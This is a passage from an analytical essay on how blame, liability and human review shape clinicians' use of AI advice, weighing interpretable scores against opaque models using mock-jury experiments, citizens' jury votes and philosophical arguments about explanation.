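| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first study, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. The American public thus gave more weight to following the AI than to following ordinary medical practice. Physicians who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest ratings, because they neither followed the AI nor gave the standard dose.

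When Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in the United States, the advantage of following the AI was only 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the repeat also worded the question a little differently. The advantage was even smaller among the German public. In every group, though, physicians who accepted standard advice got significantly better ratings than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose in the later study, physicians got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the advice.

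These ratings are not verdicts. Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought the physician's decision was one a reasonable physician could have made. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors, who might have changed the participants' minds.

### How blame changes the decision to override

Suppose a physician thinks there is a probability *w* that a model's recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the chance of being held liable after accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, and *R* the chance after rejecting advice that turns out to be right. If both mistakes do equal harm, overriding carries less legal risk only when

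*w* × *A* > (1 − *w*) × *R*, or *w* > *R*/(*A* + *R*).

If jurors punish the two mistakes equally, the threshold is one half, which is also the point at which an override starts to improve accuracy. If *R* is 75% and *A* is 50%, a physician who wants only to avoid liability needs to be 60% sure that the model is wrong. This higher threshold reduces accuracy only slightly, since a hundred forgone overrides, each 55% likely to be right, would have added only ten correct decisions. But if *R* were nine times *A*, the physician would have to be 90% sure. With an accurate model that would rarely happen, so the physician would keep the final decision but almost always follow the model.

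The 60% threshold uses numbers from the brain-bleed experiment, where both AI conditions involved a missed bleed. The incentive for radiologists is more lopsided than the formula suggests. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm causes unnecessary tests and worry but is much less likely to face a lawsuit like the one in the experiment, while one who accepts a wrong all-clear still loses that lawsuit half the time. The safest course for the radiologist is to report a bleed whenever the AI does, and often when it doesn't. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State Health News that disagreeing with AI is too risky and that patients bear the consequences.

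Some physicians worry about being blamed for decisions they make with AI advice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who used software to find brain bleeds worried about their legal position when they overrode it. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* had similar fears about psychiatry. One expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". Neither study measured whether such fears change decisions. The best evidence that they might comes from the Kentucky judges Albright studied, who became more lenient when an official recommendation gave them some protection from blame.

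The law is unsettled. Sánchez notes that a clinician might be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a right one. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* adds that as accurate tools become part of normal care, courts could find physicians negligent for ignoring them. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

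Faas and colleagues tested how making a purely formal decision affects people. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose an action whenever the drone got into trouble. The screen showed six actions, but software left only one, two, four or all six available, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

People with a single option chose faster and more accurately, but felt less responsible for the crash. They could refuse that option, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. A designer could therefore easily restore the feeling of responsibility by adding a useless second option, without giving the overseer any real control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They didn't ask outsiders whom they would blame, so the experiment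 can't show whether the public would excuse an overseer who had only one option.

### Whether an explanation moves the blame

None of these mock-jury experiments varied whether the AI explained its advice. An explanation could hurt a physician who overrode good advice, because a lawyer could ask why the physician ignored a stated reason. It could also help the physician if the reason was visibly weak. The studies also provide no direct evidence on whether jurors treat a points score differently from a neural network.

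*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) is the closest study, but in its experiments the AI made the decision itself. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI rejected a job applicant. The AI's decision came with no explanation, with the explanation that the applicant lacked experience, or with the explanation that she was a woman. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI classified a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical, again with no explanation, an ordinary medical one or a sexist one.

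The ordinary reasons made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the organisation using it. The sexist reasons increased blame for the developer in both experiments. They also increased blame for the company and, compared with an ordinary reason, for the hospital. The groups were large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so ordinary reasons may have a small effect that the study missed.

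This suggests that an explanation affects blame mainly when it reveals something wrong. That makes explanations useful for accountability if they are true. A post hoc explanation that listed only Taylor's experience would not have revealed the discrimination.

Organisations can't count on AI advice to protect them from blame better than human advice would. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when people followed selfish advice, observers held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI adviser (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7). But they did not punish the person who followed the advice any less when it came from a human. Blame for acting on a recommendation therefore stays largely with the person who follows it, at least in this simple situation.

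### Stated reasons and real reasons

People who have followed a model's advice often give other reasons for their decision. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants made everyday choices, some involving purchases and donations, after talking to an AI agent that gave recommendations. Most gave practical reasons, such as price, or personal ones, such as habit, and mentioned the agent less often.

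Their reasons may still be true, since the price may really have decided the matter, but nobody can tell from the reasons alone. Suppose 50 of 100 clinicians would prescribe a drug without advice and 65 would prescribe it when a model recommends it, so the advice adds 15 prescriptions. All 65 can point to the patient's age and blood pressure, and everything they say about the patient may be correct. Even the clinicians whom the advice persuaded may not know that it did.

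Whether this matters depends on why someone wants the reasons. A patient contesting the prescription needs to know which facts are supposed to justify it. If the blood pressure reading is false, the patient can challenge it regardless of what persuaded the clinician. An investigator trying to prevent another mistake needs to know what caused this one. If a faulty model influenced 15 clinicians and all of them cite the patient's age, the investigator may blame their judgement and leave the model in use.

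According to Sánchez, Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, and their reason should not simply be that the system gave it. This would leave a useful record of disagreements, but a clinician swayed by the model could still cite the patient's age as the reason. I think recording the clinician's view before the advice appears would reveal more, because any later change would be visible. Where it is safe, a hospital could also compare decisions made with and without the advice, as the Dane County trial did, so it would not have to rely on anyone's account of those decisions.

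### Why a little control helps

Leaving people some control can also make them more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) note that people often abandon an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect, even when it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, the researchers paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. According to the abstract, this held even when the researchers severely restricted the adjustments, and people's forecasts were better as a result.

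Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can reduce overall error even if the adjustments make those forecasts worse on average, because more people may then use the algorithm. In an invented example, people's own forecasts are off by 30 points on average, while the algorithm's are off by 20, or by 22 after people adjust them. If 40% of people use the algorithm when they can't change its forecasts, and the rest rely on their own, the average error is 26 points. If 75% use it when they can make adjustments, the average error is 24.

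This is a practical argument for a limited override where staff are free to ignore the model. For example, a clinic could let clinicians move a stroke score up or down by one point. A clinician could then raise the score of the patient with cardiomyopathy from zero to one, which changes the advice to "consider", but could not raise it enough to change the advice to "treat". The argument doesn't apply where an institution can require staff to follow the model, and Dietvorst and colleagues studied numerical forecasts, not prescriptions.

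Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and cite how widely people rely on search engines and film recommendations. This is compatible with the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe, which appears especially after people learn that an algorithm makes mistakes, as people in a hospital or court eventually will.

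### Accuracy or an explanation

The people who use a model are usually not the people it affects. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public which kind of system they would want making decisions about people. In February 2019, they held two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 people who roughly matched the population. The jurors spent five days hearing experts and discussing four scenarios, then voted on three automated systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and one gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

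| Votes out of 36 | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis and seldom asks how the doctor reached it. In the other two settings, they valued explanations because humans could use them to find and correct bias, and because people could learn from them and improve their prospects. A rejected applicant can act on the reason for a decision, which a kidney patient usually can't do.

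The votes also differ from what people say about automation in general. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. In a national survey, 64% gave the same answers. Yet nearly all the jurors chose an automated black box for kidneys after comparing it with specific alternatives. A hospital that asks patients only whether they are comfortable with AI will learn little about what they would choose.

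These results are a good reason not to demand explanations everywhere on the public's behalf, but they don't show that patients want opaque models. The researchers fixed the accuracy levels to create a clear choice. On many medical datasets in table form, an interpretable model is nearly as accurate as an opaque one, and if the accuracies had been equal, the jurors would have had no reason to give up the explanation. The researchers also didn't offer a human advised by a model as an option. The juries were small and met before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have shifted since.

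### Feeling fairly treated

Studies that Lima and colleagues review suggest that people prefer a human to decide when the stakes are high or the outcome is very uncertain, as in medicine. People rate an algorithm's decision as less fair than a human's identical decision in tasks that seem to need human skills, such as hiring, but not in mechanical tasks, such as scheduling work.

Since the decisions were identical, the difference in perceived fairness can't reflect the results. The same review cites evidence that people react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. An agency that replaced a biased official with an equally biased model might therefore receive fewer complaints while treating people no better.

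Feeling fairly treated still has value, and someone refused a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to a person who listens. But an agency that offers hearings for this reason should check separately whether they make its decisions more accurate.

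## Whether human review makes an opaque model acceptable

Hospitals and courts keep people in their decisions for several reasons, and some then treat the person's presence as permission to use a model that nobody can inspect. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The opaque model is more accurate than the interpretable one.
2. A human reviews its advice and can reject it.
3. The human can catch its serious errors without seeing its reasons.
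4. The human can answer for the result.

Therefore the opaque model is the better adviser.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. Clinicians may catch many of the stroke network's serious errors and still decide more accurately with the points score, because they catch even more of the score's errors. A defender of the network also has to show that clinicians gain more from its accuracy than they lose by not seeing its reasons.

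### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs more than the power to reject advice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job well. A clinician who can refuse to prescribe has the power, but whether they have the knowledge depends on the task. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County could check a score against the family's file, but a clinician has nothing to check a 5% risk of stroke against.

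*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to give people control. A hospital's log may record that a clinician approved every recommendation, but not whether the clinician could have recognised a bad one. A better test, from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), is whether oversight makes harm rarer and less severe, including the harm people do by rejecting good advice.

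### Medicine's other black boxes

The philosopher Alex London gave the best-known defence of opaque models in medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts his argument that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors trust these drugs because they help patients. A plausible explanation can also be dangerous. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence of some offsetting benefit, is "a lethal prejudice".

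London also argues that a model that ranks pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk correctly predicts what happens under standard care, which for them includes intensive care. The model becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who can do without that care. London would therefore approve each model for particular tasks, as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and test it against standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients. This is sensible, but someone has to notice that the task has changed. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed because one of the models had produced a rule they could read.

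Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general defence, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Medical staff can trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses if they have good evidence that it is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls the theory externalist, because the justification comes from outside the algorithm. Four kinds of evidence count:

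- tests of the program against known solutions and experimental data
- checks that a result isn't an artefact of the way the developers built the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts in the field

A good accuracy score is not enough to make an opaque model acceptable. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would still be unacceptable, because experts know that the shape of a person's face is not evidence of criminality.

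Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem, because users then have to trust the program that produces them, which may be just as opaque as the first. This is a strong objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points score, which needs no second program because adding up the points shows how the score was reached.

London's defence relies on testing, and Durán and Jongsma's relies on the reliability of the process, so neither depends on a human catching the model's errors. Durán and Jongsma still want a physician to make the final decision, because an algorithm can't settle which risks are worth running. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first. The need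 to weigh such risks is a good reason to leave the decision to a person, but it gives no assurance that the algorithm's estimate is right.

One argument about accountability is that physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though few could fully explain how the scanners work. The comparison shows that a person can be responsible for using a tool they don't fully understand. But a hospital can test a scanner on an object of known shape. It can't test a network that estimates stroke risk in the same way, because no patient's true risk is known.

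### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug trial measures what happens to patients after doctors prescribe the drug, including patients who forget to take it. An accuracy score measures how well a model's predictions match outcomes before anyone has used those predictions to make a decision. The stroke network's accuracy score is therefore closer to a promising laboratory result than to the trial evidence for aspirin. Some opaque models do have trial evidence, such as the breast-screening software tested in the MASAI trial.

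The results of even a good trial can go out of date. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change, and so do the populations they describe. In the paper's example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, and an algorithm learns to treat ambiguous scans from that district as serious. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates those scans as serious, so some people have surgery they don't need. The mistake is hard to see because a patient who has a harmless tumour removed stays well, and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal it.

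An interpretable score would also go out of date, but anyone who could read the line "lives near the factory: two points" would know to remove it when the factory closed.

### Judging the model and its users together

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a model benefits patients only through what clinicians and patients do with it. They argue that clinicians may reject correct advice from a system they can't understand, and cite research suggesting that people are more prone to this when an algorithm seems opaque. Patients could therefore benefit more from a less accurate model that clinicians use well. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice.

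This shows that accuracy alone can't settle the choice, but it doesn't show which model is better. One of Hatherley and colleagues' examples even counts against their view. A pathologist in an earlier study said that a system that marks suspicious tissue didn't have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would look at the marked area anyway. They take this to mean that understanding the system's reasons can matter more than its accuracy, but a pathologist who can look at the tissue may not need the reasons either.

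They also separate explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. The stroke score explains why a woman of 70 with high blood pressure has two points, but it doesn't justify giving a point for high blood pressure. That justification comes from studies of other patients, the same sort of outside evidence that Durán and Jongsma want for black boxes. A clinician can check how a readable score was applied to this patient, but still has to take the weights largely on trust.

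Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even people who care only about outcomes should usually favour explainable systems. One reason is that accurate advice often fails to produce accurate decisions. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the model. In another, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. Those who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as before, and Buijsman thinks explanations reduce that danger.

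Buijsman admits that most experiments find little benefit from explanations, but notes that participants often couldn't predict the model any better after seeing them. If the explanations therefore failed to produce understanding, the experiments are weak evidence about what understanding would do. The apartment experiments count against this defence, because people who saw the short formula were the best at predicting it but still corrected its worst mistake less than others did.

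The other reason is that an opaque model's mistakes may last longer. The cause is sometimes easy to guess, as when the model behind Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose when nobody can see the model's reasoning. Suppose the interpretable model starts with 160 errors per 1,000 cases and the opaque one with 135. If staff can remove a tenth of the interpretable model's remaining errors each year and none of the opaque model's, the interpretable model makes fewer errors after two years, with about 130. The result depends on those rates of correction, which Buijsman doesn't estimate. Developers can also retrain an opaque model without knowing why it failed.

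Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque model that still produces better results after all this. The dispute with London is therefore mostly about what trials would show.

### Reasons that people can contest

Some philosophers think people are owed reasons even when giving them doesn't improve the results. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases this claim on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who can't avoid an institution need to be able to influence its rules, plan their lives around them and challenge mistakes.

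Evidence that something is wrong may not be enough for a person to recognize an unfair decision. Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs that required a personality test and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants in Behm's position would not have complained, because few people can tell that using a trait is unfair without knowing why the employer considers it relevant.

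She thinks institutions could still decide with a complex model and explain its decisions by simpler rules that describe roughly how it works. Her example is an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments, which treated income as if people earned it evenly over the year. Anyone who learns this rule can see the mistake. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the program would count A$1,000 every fortnight, so the benefits paid in the months without work would look like an overpayment.

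But that rule was already simple, so a simple description of it was accurate. A short rule that approximates a neural network will be wrong about some people, and they may be the ones with the best grounds for complaint.

Other philosophers doubt that there is any general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz argue that people can defend themselves with an explanation only if it is true and they can check it. Requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the relevant criteria as they go. They think institutions sometimes owe full explanations anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

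These grounds apply much more clearly to a prison sentence than to a stroke estimate, which fits the votes of the English citizens' juries. But the premise that a human can answer for the result has limits. A judge can listen to a defendant and take the blame for a bad sentence, but can't explain a risk score without being told the reasons for it. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people a duty of consideration, and that using an opaque system can breach it. If that is right, having a human approve the decision doesn't repair the breach.

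### What could replace inspection

If reviewers can't inspect a model's reasoning, a hospital needs other grounds for relying on its advice. There are at least four possible grounds, and they serve different purposes.

Trials of clinicians working with the model come closest to the evidence for a drug, because they measure what happens when clinicians use it. They are also expensive, because they can need many patients. Suppose 2% of patients have a stroke within a year under the points score, and better advice would cut this to 1.7%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing clinicians' decisions on past cases needs far fewer patients, but shows only whether the decisions improve.

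A stated risk helps only if it is right for the patient in question. Suppose the network gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk of stroke and 50 of them have one. The network looks perfectly calibrated. But if 100 of those patients have cardiomyopathy and 20 of the strokes occur among them, their risk is 20%, while everyone else's is about 3%. People also respond weakly to accuracy figures. In an experiment that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate.

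An auditor who compared outcomes for patients with and without cardiomyopathy would find that problem without examining the network's internals. Buijsman reports a similar argument by the philosopher Krishnan that the pattern of outcomes is enough to detect discrimination. But auditors have to think of the right comparison, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that access to inputs and outputs alone may not be enough for a rigorous audit. An audit can also show that a model fails 5% of patients, but that doesn't tell a clinician whether a particular patient is one of them.

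Evidence the human can verify is the only direct support for the premise that a reviewer can catch errors without seeing the model's reasons. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the model provides. Buijsman proposes changing what the model is for. One system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart, rather than estimating whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians can then base the decision on test results they understand. At a health insurer, software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees who decide without its help, so every refusal comes from someone who can explain it.

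If an opaque model suggests tests and a clinician makes the diagnosis, some of the opacity moves to the choice of tests. The clinician can explain the diagnosis from the test results, but perhaps not why the model never suggested another test that would have changed it.

### One hospital, two advisers

Suppose a hospital has to choose between the points score and the stroke network. It takes the records of 500 past patients, and a panel of specialists agrees on which of them should have received anticoagulants. The hospital then asks its clinicians to decide the same cases, some using the score and others the network.

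| Per 500 patients | Points score | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own errors | 75 | 60 |
| Errors that clinicians correct | 26 | 12 |
| Right answers that clinicians spoil | 14 | 16 |
| Errors left | 63 | 64 |

The network is more accurate, but that advantage disappears when clinicians review its advice and can reject it. The hospital therefore can't use the review to justify the network. If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital should use the network's estimates and tell clinicians not to change them. That would result in 60 errors, three fewer than clinicians make with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

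Because the interpretable score and the opaque model are so close in accuracy, the hospital has good reason to choose the score. A patient can spot a blood pressure reading that belongs to someone else, and a clinician can show how much the error changes the score.

A much better network would change the answer. If it made only 30 errors by itself, insisting on the score would leave 33 more patients in every 500 with the wrong treatment. The hospital should then prefer the network, provided it tests the results in practice, audits them by type of patient and repeats the checks as its patients change. Clinicians wouldn't second-guess the estimate, but they would still discuss with each patient whether the risk of stroke justifies the risk of bleeding, which is the role Durán and Jongsma give them. The hospital should also tell patients plainly that testing, not the doctor's signature, protects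 them against a wrong estimate.

The hospital could also use both models. If it can't give everyone a heart ultrasound promptly, it could train a network to detect signs of cardiomyopathy in the ECG and scan the flagged patients first, while the score continues to guide treatment. A clinician can check each flag against the ultrasound without knowing what prompted it. A false alarm uses up an early scan, and a patient the network misses waits their turn as before, as long as clinicians don't assume that unflagged patients are healthy.
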